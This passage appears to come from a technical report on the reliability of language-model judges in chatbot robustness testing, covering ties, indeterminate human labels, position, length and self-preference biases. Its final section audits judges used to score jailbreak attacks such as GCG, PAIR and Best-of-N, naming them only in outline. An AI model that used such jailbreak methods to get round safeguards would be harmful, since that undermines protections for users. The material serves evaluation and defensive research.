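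That is an improvement if the goal is to find the best answer. In a robustness test, however, a judge that picks a winner so often could report a difference where there is none. Tied pointwise scores do not prove that two answers are equally acceptable either, since one answer was preferred in all 3,662 of these ties.

Pairwise judges don't always avoid ties, however. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two texts was more relevant to a search query and found tie rates from about 24% to over 45%. Ties became more common as the two texts got closer in relevance. When the models chose a text, they were right at least 85% of the time. They mostly erred by calling a tie when one text was better, which could cause a robustness test to miss failures. Their stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong choices, so it did not help identify the errors.

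Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) test ties most directly in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They took answers to factual questions from HotpotQA and made a second version of each with the same content plus source titles, citation markers and similar decoration. The correct verdict was therefore a tie, which the judges could choose. When simply asked for a preference, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

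Versions with source labels had the strongest effect, and added length did not explain the preference. The judges' explanations often described the decorated answer as better supported or easier to verify. If a perturbation made a chatbot add or drop its source labels, the judge could therefore report a failure on most sound pairs.

Zhao and colleagues then tried five prompts of increasing strictness. The first asked for a preference, the next warned against rewarding citations, and the last they called "strict tie-required". In some pairs, the decorated answer was slightly less specific, which people mostly did not consider a clear difference. On those pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 50.5% of the time under the plain prompt and never under the strictest one. When one answer was false, the judges still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time.

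The stricter prompts also made judges miss real differences in quality, which Zhao and colleagues call a loss of resolution. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the decorated one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of these pairs. As the prompts became stricter, the judges began to call these pairs ties, some of them before the strictest prompt.

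Such a tie may be the right verdict in a robustness test. As with the shop's refund deadline, that depends on whether the requirement covers what the answer left out. The prompt should therefore include both an instruction to ignore style and a description of which omissions make an answer unacceptable.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the trade-off by splitting the judge's task into two calls. The first call rewrote each answer in a common format without its citations and recorded what the answer claimed and left out. The second compared the two records. This way, the judges chose the better plain answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. The method needs an extra call for each comparison, and they present it as a baseline for audits, not as a finished judge.

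Training a judge on human verdicts may also help. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of chatbot replies that gave the same answer but placed the same advertisement differently. People and judges could choose either reply or a tie. Even the most stable of eight frontier judges changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the replies were shown in the opposite order. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on the human verdicts, predicted those verdicts better than all eight. A tester with many labelled pairs could try the same approach, although the study measured preferences about advertisements rather than whether answers were acceptable.

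### When more than one verdict is defensible

Testers can measure a judge's reliability only as well as their reference labels allow, and people sometimes consider more than one label right. The labels usually come from forced choice, where each person must pick one verdict even if two seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, instead ask each person to select every verdict they consider reasonable, which together form a response set. The tester then sets a threshold, τ, and counts an item as a failure if more than that share of people included "failure" in their sets.

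Suppose ten people rate the shop chatbot's short answer, which leaves out the 30-day deadline. Three think it is clearly acceptable, two think it clearly isn't, and five could accept either verdict. If all five choose "acceptable" when they have to pick, the answer passes the forced-choice vote by 8 to 2. But seven of the ten consider "unacceptable" a reasonable verdict, so the answer fails when τ is 50%. A judge that rejected it would be wrong according to the forced-choice label but right according to the label based on τ.

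Neither label is the true one. A shop with a legal duty to state the deadline might set a low threshold, while another might set it at 80% and pass the answer. The advantage of response sets is that the shop chooses the threshold openly instead of letting the label depend on how five undecided people happen to choose.

Using forced-choice labels instead of response sets can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, and the judges they selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those they selected with response sets. In an example from their code's README, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under the standard method.

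A case study in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how large the effect can be. Five judges decided whether online comments were toxic. The human labels combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one option, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed none would, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge and matched the human decision on 61% of comments, while Mistral Small matched on 6%. When they assumed 40% would, Mistral Small matched on 100% and Claude on 42%.

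This extreme example doesn't show that Mistral Small understood toxicity. It presumably went from 6% to 100% because it called nearly everything toxic, and under the second assumption nearly every comment counted as toxic. Evaluators who use response sets still need to look at both kinds of error.

The main problem arises when people and judges lean in different directions on undecided items. In simulations for the earlier version, agreement with forced-choice labels then became an unreliable way to select a judge. One remedy is to add an option such as "either verdict is reasonable". In the simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for selecting a judge as three without it. According to an estimate in the README, testers who already have forced-choice labels can reconstruct the remaining labels reasonably well by collecting both kinds on about 100 items.

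### What a direct test would report

A study of equal acceptability would start with real pairs of answers from several chatbots, each pair responding to a question and a version of it changed in a common way, such as by typing errors or paraphrasing. People would see both versions of the question and mark each answer as acceptable, unacceptable or open to either verdict. The researchers would also add pairs with small differences that matter, such as a missing "not", a changed number or a dropped condition, and pairs with harmless differences, such as an extra caveat. The language model judges would then mark the same answers using the same three labels.

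The study should also vary whether judges can declare a tie. *Language Model Council* (2024) used a suitable procedure to test judges on emotional dilemmas. It ran each comparison five times with one prompt and five times with a trivially reworded one, repeated this with the answers in the opposite order, and compared sets of verdict options with and without a tie.

The most useful result would be a table that sets the judge's verdicts against the reference labels. Here is an invented one for 100 test pairs:

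| Reference label | Judge reports a failure | Judge passes the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| No failure | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the reference labels on 90 of the 100 pairs, but it flags only 5 of the 10 real failures, a true positive rate of 50%. It passes 85 of the 90 sound pairs, a true negative rate of 94%. Only 5 of the 10 failures it reports are real, a precision of 50%, so developers who work through its list would spend about half their effort on false alarms. Kappa is 0.44.

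The reported failure rate is still exactly right, at 10%, but only because the two kinds of error happen to be equally common. If the developers started from a worse chatbot with 30 real failures per 100 pairs and cut them to 2, a judge with the same error rates would understate the first figure as about 19 and overstate the second as about 6.

There is also little reason to expect the two kinds of error to balance. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' responses respect human rights, compared four judges with human labels. Three missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite. The imbalance was greatest for Fanar, partly because its safety filter blocked it from judging many of the violations. Its ratio of missed violations to false alarms was about twenty to one under one prompt and five to one under another that included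 examples.

A table like the one above would still leave the true positive rate uncertain. If the judge detects five of ten real failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Narrowing it to roughly ten points either side takes about 100 real failures, which means labelling about 1,000 pairs if one in ten fails.

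## Experiments on order, length and self-preference

Some of a judge's errors come from features unrelated to whether an answer is acceptable. Researchers have mostly studied the order in which the judge sees the answers, their length, and which model wrote them. To test for a bias, they change one of these features, keep the content the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Swapping the two answers

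A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because of its position. To detect this, researchers show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. A judge that responds only to content picks the same answer both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

Norman and colleagues also calculated a bias score, |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of verdicts that answer A wins, counted over both orders. A judge with no preference for either place should score 0, and one that always picks the first answer should score 0.5. On MT-Bench, the scores of the 21 judges ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Here are seven of the judges for which the study also reports flip rates:

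| Judge | Bias score, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
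| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

A judge with a low bias score can still change its verdict when the order of the answers changes. MiniMax M2.7 scores only 0.020 but does so on 18.1% of pairs, presumably because it sometimes favours the first position and sometimes the second. Most judges are also more sensitive to order on difficult material. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

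The last column shows test-retest reliability, or how consistently a judge repeats its verdict on the same item. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. The two most repeatable judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the two highest bias scores. Qwen's individual runs matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. A tester who checks a judge only by running it again could therefore end up choosing one of the most biased.

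The bias scores should be interpreted with some caution. If the judge always picks a winner, a pair can move P(A) away from 0.5 only when the judge picks the same position in both orders, so the score can be at most half the flip rate. But Qwen's score is about equal to its flip rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is higher than its flip rate. Ties might explain this, because a judge that called 10% of pairs ties and had no preference for either position would have a P(A) of 0.45 and a score of 0.05. Norman and colleagues do not explain how they counted ties here, so the flip rate is the safer figure.

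### Why close pairs are the most exposed

*DIAL (2026)*, a paper on correcting judges for position bias, cites earlier evidence that the effect of order depends on the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, provide a way to estimate the effect on answers of equal quality. They built sets of 30 answers out of true and false statements, so that they knew how good each answer was. Fifteen judges then compared the answers in both orders, and the researchers fitted this model to the verdicts:

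Pr(first answer wins) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The coefficient c measures a preference for elaborate answers, and κ measures a preference for whichever answer comes first. The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability. If the two answers are equally good and equally elaborate, only κ is left in the total.

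For Claude Sonnet 4.6, κ was 1.42, which means it would pick the first of two equal answers about 81% of the time. GPT-5.1 would pick the first answer 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-chat only 8%.

Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in the same Claude model, with a score of 0.015 and a flip rate of 4.1%. The two results can both be right. Many MT-Bench pairs come from chatbots of different ability and are easy to tell apart, and the judge may call a tie, whereas the model that Xu and colleagues fitted has no tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the best five answers in every set despite its large κ, so position seems to have decided only the close comparisons. A robustness test consists mainly of close comparisons. (The Claude estimate rests on just three sets of answers, so the exact percentage could easily change.)

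A tester can't correct for a judge's position bias with a published figure, because even the direction of the bias varies between studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no preference for either position in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. When it compared summaries of news articles for *BayesJudge*, order affected 908 of its verdicts. In 794 of these cases it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one it chose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer in both of these studies, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions.

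Judges did well in two tests with identical answers, but these results are weak evidence of how they treat real test pairs, because spotting a duplicate is much easier than recognising that two differently worded answers are equally acceptable. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and found a net preference of at most 4 percentage points for either position. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a DeepSeek judge called a tie in 95.8% of 4,000 comparisons of an answer with itself.

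The measured bias also depends on how the tester's software reads the verdict. To save money, some programs take the verdict from the probabilities the judge assigns to its first token (the first piece of text it would write), without letting it write a reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have opened with a verdict. With the first-token method, 89.7% of the verdicts flipped when the answers were swapped, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its reply first. The method changed the judge's accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a tester who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the effect on bias.

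Position bias can create false failures in a robustness test. Suppose the tester asks which answer is better and always shows the original answer first. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first on 15% of the pairs with no real failure, all of those pairs count as failures. If the tester always shows the original second, none of them do, but the judge may miss real failures. Randomising the order for each pair is fairer to both answers but still leaves false alarms on about 7.5% of the pairs with no real failure.

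### When the two orders disagree

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues did for MT-Bench. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this rule. Under it, a robustness test counts a failure only if the original answer wins in both orders.

The rule removes false alarms caused by position, but it also counts contradictory verdicts as evidence that the answers are equal. If a judge always picks the first answer, it picks the original in one order and the perturbed version in the other, so the rule records a tie for every pair. The failure rate is then 0%, and every chatbot passes, including one that refuses every refund when a customer misspells "receipt".

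Soumik cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu, in which eight of nine judges showed "always-A" behaviour on pairwise tasks. Even if a judge follows position on only a fifth of the real failures, the rule turns that fifth into ties, and the true positive rate cannot exceed 80%.

Soumik tested how the rule affects agreement with human labels, using 400 MT-Bench comparisons and about 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other may look more attractive.

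| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The rule helped a little on MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties. It raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, for example, and some of the new ties will have matched human ties by chance. On LLMBar, where a tie is never right, agreement fell for every judge, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A real failure in a robustness test is like an LLMBar pair, with one acceptable answer and one unacceptable one, so the small gains on MT-Bench are a poor reason to trust the rule.

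A better procedure keeps contradictions separate from ties. *The Format is the Filter* shows how to do this with graded verdicts, which run from +2 ("A much better") through 0 (a tie) to −2 ("B much better"), where A is whichever answer comes first. If v₁ is the verdict in the original order and v₂ the verdict after the swap, then

q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2 and b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2,

where q is the preference for one of the answers and b the preference for a place. A judge that calls a tie both times has q = 0 and b = 0. One that declares the first answer much better both times has q = 0 and b = 2. The usual rule records a tie in both cases, but b tells them apart. Among the paper's three judges, DeepSeek and Qwen had a small preference for the second place but still tracked quality, while a preference for the first place dominated the verdicts of Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. The method assumes that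 the five verdicts are evenly spaced, so it can be inaccurate near the ends of the scale.

With plain verdicts, the tester can simply report how many pairs were contradictory. Suppose that a judge gives these results on 1,000 test pairs:

| Result over both orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Original answer wins both times | 40 |
| Perturbed answer wins both times | 10 |
| Tie both times | 800 |
| The two verdicts differ | 150 |

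The usual rule gives a failure rate of 4%, so the chatbot passes if the threshold is 8%. But even if all the consistent verdicts are right, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 19%, because any of the 150 contradictory pairs might be a real failure. People should label these pairs first. The tester can also add known failures, such as pairs in which the perturbed answer is "No, we need the receipt", to check that the judge flags them in both orders.

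Pointwise judging avoids the order of the two answers altogether, but it makes self-preference more of a problem, as explained below.

### Whether judges still favour longer answers

Verbosity bias means favouring a longer answer whatever its quality. It was a serious concern with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version, which corrects the win rates for differences in length after the judging.

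Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that verbosity is now much less of a practical concern, but caution that they tested only one prompt.

These figures may be wrong, because the audit pools verdicts from both orders and a mistake in how the software combines them could force the correlation towards zero. Let d be the length of the first answer minus the length of the second, and let v be +1 if the first answer wins and −1 if the second wins. If a judge always picks the longer answer, d × v is positive. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of both d and v, so the product stays positive and pooling doesn't hide the preference. But if the software converts the verdicts back to the original labels but not the lengths, the two orders contribute d × v and −d × v,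 which add up to zero however strongly the judge favours long answers.

Norman and colleagues do not say how they coded the swapped pairs, so it is unclear whether this happened. The correlations are suspiciously small, though. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance, and all 21 values are about half that or less. The judges saw the same pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Better answers also tend to be somewhat longer, so a judge that usually agrees with people should show some positive correlation with length. Xu and colleagues report that people preferred the longer answer 56% of the time in the ordinary part of LLMBar.

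Other 2026 papers still find a preference for length in many judges. In 50 of Soumik's 375 controlled pairs, one answer is an expanded version of the other with no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. Another 25 pairs contain a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one is better.

| Judge | Net preference for longer answer, no new facts | Picks complete answer over cut one |
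|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The net preference is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. Norman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001 for the same Llama model that has a net preference of 0.44 here. The two tests differ in several ways, but a judge with that preference seems unlikely to be almost unaffected by length on MT-Bench.

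Newer and stronger models seem less biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), adding a harmless block of padding produced a bias score of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. In Xu and colleagues' model, the estimated preference for elaborate answers (c) was 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The kind of extra text also affects the verdict. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it chose the more elaborate answer every time, but it penalised obvious filler. A test that only adds filler could therefore miss a judge's preference for text that merely sounds more thorough.

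Formatting had an even larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When two answers said the same thing, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose, four of the five judges had net preferences of 0.40 to 0.76 for the formatted version. GPT-4o's was only 0.10. Two people who read 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, and the two readers agreed on only about half the pairs, but the gap is large. If a carelessly typed question leads a chatbot to reply in plain sentences instead of bullet points, a judge could report the change in format as a drop in quality.

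### Separating a preference for length from a preference for quality

If a judge usually prefers a chatbot's longer answers, the judge might be biased, or the longer answers might be better. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons between the answers can settle which is true. In their model, raising the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the judge's bias toward such answers by the same amount leaves the predicted probability of every verdict unchanged, so both explanations fit the data equally well. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help in any of the 48 sets they tried.

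Any program meant to remove verbosity bias using only the judge's verdicts relies on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. When that assumption is wrong, the correction makes the judge's verdicts worse. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries in which people tended to prefer longer ones, the correction lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%.

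The solution is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. The quality is then equal by design, so any consistent preference must come from the presentation. A tester could add a sentence such as "Our refund policy is designed to make this process straightforward" to some of the shop chatbot's acceptable answers and check whether the verdicts change.

Verbosity bias affects a failure rate mainly when the perturbation changes the length of the answers. If typing errors in the prompts make a chatbot's replies shorter but no less acceptable, a judge that favours long answers will raise false alarms. If the errors make the replies longer and less accurate, the judge may miss failures. Before running the judge, the tester can compare the average lengths of the answers to the original and perturbed prompts. Similar averages make the bias less likely to raise or lower the overall failure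 rate, although it can still cause errors on individual pairs.

### What counts as self-preference

Self-preference means that a judge favours text from itself or its model family more than the text's quality warrants. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked this to judges' ability to recognise their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues instead proposed that judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

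A tester might try to avoid self-preference by choosing a judge from another company. This should work if judges favour text they recognise as their own. It may not work if they favour familiar text in general, because models from different companies can write in similar ways.

The last part of the definition, "beyond what the text's quality warrants", is the hardest to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) handles this by using judges from other model families as a reference. In the paper, a judge's choice of its own summary counts as legitimate self-preference if the reference judges agree, and as illegitimate if they prefer the other model's summary. However, the reference judges can also be wrong, and may share some of the errors of the judge they check.

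Questions with verifiable answers test self-preference better, because a judge's preference for its own wrong answer over another model's correct one is clearly undeserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that this harmful self-preference persisted, particularly on questions where the judge performed poorly. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

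A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. If it can't solve a maths problem, it might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as easily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for this by using answers from stand-in models of similar ability as a baseline, so that only the extra preference for the judge's own answers counts as self-preference.

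On MATH500, a set of maths problems, this correction reduced the measured self-preference by 98.76% on average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, seven of 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers. On code generation, the correction moved Qwen2.5-72B from the third-least biased judge to the most biased.

These results suggest that self-preference is less widespread than earlier studies indicated, but that helps a robustness tester only a little. If the judge passes a wrong answer, the test misses the failure whether the judge favoured its own writing or lacked the information to spot the error. The cause does affect the remedy, since switching to a different model family may help with self-preference, but a judge that lacks the refund policy needs to be given it.

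### Why self-preference can cancel in pairs but hide failures in single ratings

Most research on self-preference compares answers from two different models. In a robustness test, both answers usually come from the same chatbot, so the bias has a different effect.

Suppose the judge and the chatbot are the same model, and the judge adds 1.5 points to the chatbot's answers on a ten-point scale. The original answer deserves an 8 and the perturbed one a 5. In pairwise judging, both answers receive the same bonus, so the difference is still 3 points and the judge can still rank the perturbed answer lower.

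In pointwise judging, the tester sets a pass mark, say 6. The original answer gets 9.5 and passes. The perturbed answer should fail, but the bonus raises its score to 6.5, so it passes too and the test reports no failure. The bonus can also cause the opposite error. If the original answer deserves a 5 and the perturbed one a 3, both should fail, so the perturbation did not turn a good answer into a bad one. With the bonus they get 6.5 and 4.5, so only the perturbed answer fails and the test reports a false failure. For a chatbot whose original answers are mostly good, missed failures should be the more common error.

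Pairwise judging cancels self-preference only partly. A perturbation might make the chatbot write in a less typical style, switch languages or return a standard message written by people, and the judge might then give the two answers different bonuses. This is more likely if familiarity explains the bonus, because the bonus would then depend on the wording and not just on the author.

Self-preference can also hide a failure when the judge sees both answers at once but is asked whether each one is acceptable. The judge still compares each answer with a standard, and self-preference can lift both answers over it. Pairwise judging protects against self-preference only when the judge compares the answers with each other.

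Self-preference also matters when a tester compares the robustness of several chatbots. If the judge rates one chatbot higher because it comes from the judge's own model family, that chatbot will look more robust than it is. Choosing a more capable judge won't necessarily fix this. Soumik cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that found no strong relationship between a judge's capability and its self-preference.

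### Which remedies worked, and what they cost

Another remedy is to ask the judge to reason step by step before its verdict, which requires a longer reply but no extra calls. In Soumik's tests, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74% to 87% on LLMBar. The other four judges gained at most 4 points. Reasoning also reduced Claude's net preference for formatted answers from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

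But the remedy made verbosity bias worse in some judges. GPT-4o went from almost no preference for longer answers (−0.04) to a clear preference for them (+0.26), and Claude went from −0.12 to +0.06. A tester who adopts a remedy for one bias should therefore check the others again.

Soumik also combined reasoning, a list of five scoring criteria and the swap rule. This takes two calls per pair. On MT-Bench, it raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, to 71.0%, the highest of any combination he tried. Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison and Claude about $0.015. But the combination has the same weakness as the swap rule, and on LLMBar it lowered agreement by 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 for GPT-4o and 13 for Llama.

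Telling the judge to ignore a feature is easy, but the strict prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried also made judges miss real differences. On pairs in which the plain answer had better supporting evidence, the second-strictest prompt lowered the share of correct choices to 71.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.0% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time and otherwise called a tie.

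Their two-call method avoided this loss, but it used about four times as many tokens as a single call and cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. That is affordable for an audit of a few thousand pairs but expensive for millions. The judge may also introduce mistakes when it rewrites the answers, and nobody seems to have tested the method on pairs from a robustness test.

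A statistical correction for length can work very well if human labels show that it is needed. Xu and colleagues fitted a correction for length and formatting to GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on LLMBar. Agreement with human labels rose from 58% to 86% on a part of the benchmark where the worse answers were often longer, and fell from 94% to 93% on ordinary pairs. In Xu and colleagues' own controlled sets, swapping the order of the answers did not help judges that favoured elaborate answers. These judges identified 61% of the best answers with or without swapping, compared with 85% after a correction for length.

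Xu and colleagues suggest testing the correction on a small number of trusted comparisons and turning it on only if the corrected verdicts agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. In their experiments, this check never turned on a harmful correction when it used ten or more trusted comparisons, but even with 40 it turned on a useful one only 59% of the time. Those 40 labels cost about $0.14 when a stronger model supplied them, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own verdicts on the same set. Human labels would cost more, but the tester needs some anyway to measure the judge's false alarms and missed failures.

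## Human audits of judges in adversarial safety tests

In an adversarial safety test, the tester takes requests that a chatbot should refuse, rewrites or adds to them to try to make it comply, and counts how often it does. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge flagged at least one output as harmful. The judge's false alarms raise this rate, and harmful outputs it misses lower it.

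Judges did worst on safety in the 2024 tests by Bavaresco and colleagues described above. Judges built for safety tests did much better in some audits, but little better than chance in another.

### High agreement on validation data

Two judges from 2024 are still common in this field. HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark of harmful requests, includes a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B that they trained to recognise harmful outputs. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, gives a language model written instructions to decide whether the chatbot refused and to score how specific and convincing its answer was. StrongREJECT also has a trained version.

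Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked the HarmBench judge on 596 human-labelled outputs from the benchmark's own validation set. The judge flagged 97.4% of the outputs people had labelled harmful, and 83.5% of its flags matched the human label. Three general-purpose models with a grading prompt flagged only 6% to 65% of the harmful outputs.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two other sets of human labels. The first set covered 400 outputs, including refusals. StrongREJECT's instructions, run on a newer Qwen model, matched 89.5% of these labels, and the HarmBench judge matched 88.3%. The second set was meant to be harder because it contained no refusals, and covered 330 outputs from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them harmful. StrongREJECT's instructions matched 93.0% of these labels.

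Some weak judges again had high agreement rates. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, matched 85.5% of the labels on the harder set, but only 64.7% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. Those figures imply that it flagged 85 outputs, 30 of them harmless, and missed 18 of the 73 harmful outputs in the set.

### The "Coin Flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint and later an ICML poster, came to the far more pessimistic conclusion that judges in adversarial safety tests perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip". (It is a different paper from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, mentioned above.)

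The researchers sent 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. The five test conditions were direct prompting, with the request unchanged, and four attacks (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N).

The trained StrongREJECT judge scored the outputs, and people labelled only those that it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves, and workers on the Labelbox platform labelled another 4,272 after passing a short quiz. The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Labellers assessed whether the model had complied, regardless of whether its information was correct. The researchers reviewed 90 of the Labelbox assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

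They then compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 outputs, split evenly between harmful and harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 57% according to one passage of the paper and 53% according to another. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama's outputs under direct prompting and on 58% of the larger Gemma's.

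A judge can have low accuracy because its cutoff is badly chosen, even if it scores harmful outputs higher than harmless ones. To check for this, the researchers calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, which is too low for any cutoff to make the judge accurate.

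### Why the headline is too broad

People labelled 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so only about 22% of its flags were right. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The 78% figure conflicts with the paper's own report that the number of outputs fell from each level of the scale to the next, because the top three levels then can't hold more than 60% of the outputs.

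That is the judge's precision on flagged outputs, not its accuracy over all outputs. According to the paper, the vast majority of attack attempts fail, often with a plain refusal. A judge is right each time it passes the resulting output as safe, but the audit includes none of these correct verdicts.

The selection also affects the four other judges. Suppose that a test produces 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are harmful, and that two judges each catch 90% of the harmful outputs and raise false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. Both are therefore right 90% of the time. Suppose also that they tend to make the same mistakes:

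| Outputs | Number | How many the second judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first judge flags them | 270 | 256 |
| Harmful, first judge passes them | 30 | 14 |
| Harmless, first judge flags them | 970 | 776 |
| Harmless, first judge passes them | 8,730 | 194 |

In this invented example, people label only the outputs that the first judge flags and find that 270 of the 1,240 flags, or 22%, are right. The second judge correctly classifies about 95% of the harmful outputs in this subset but only 20% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy would be about 57% on equal numbers of each. The audit's results are therefore compatible with judges that are right on nine outputs out of ten.

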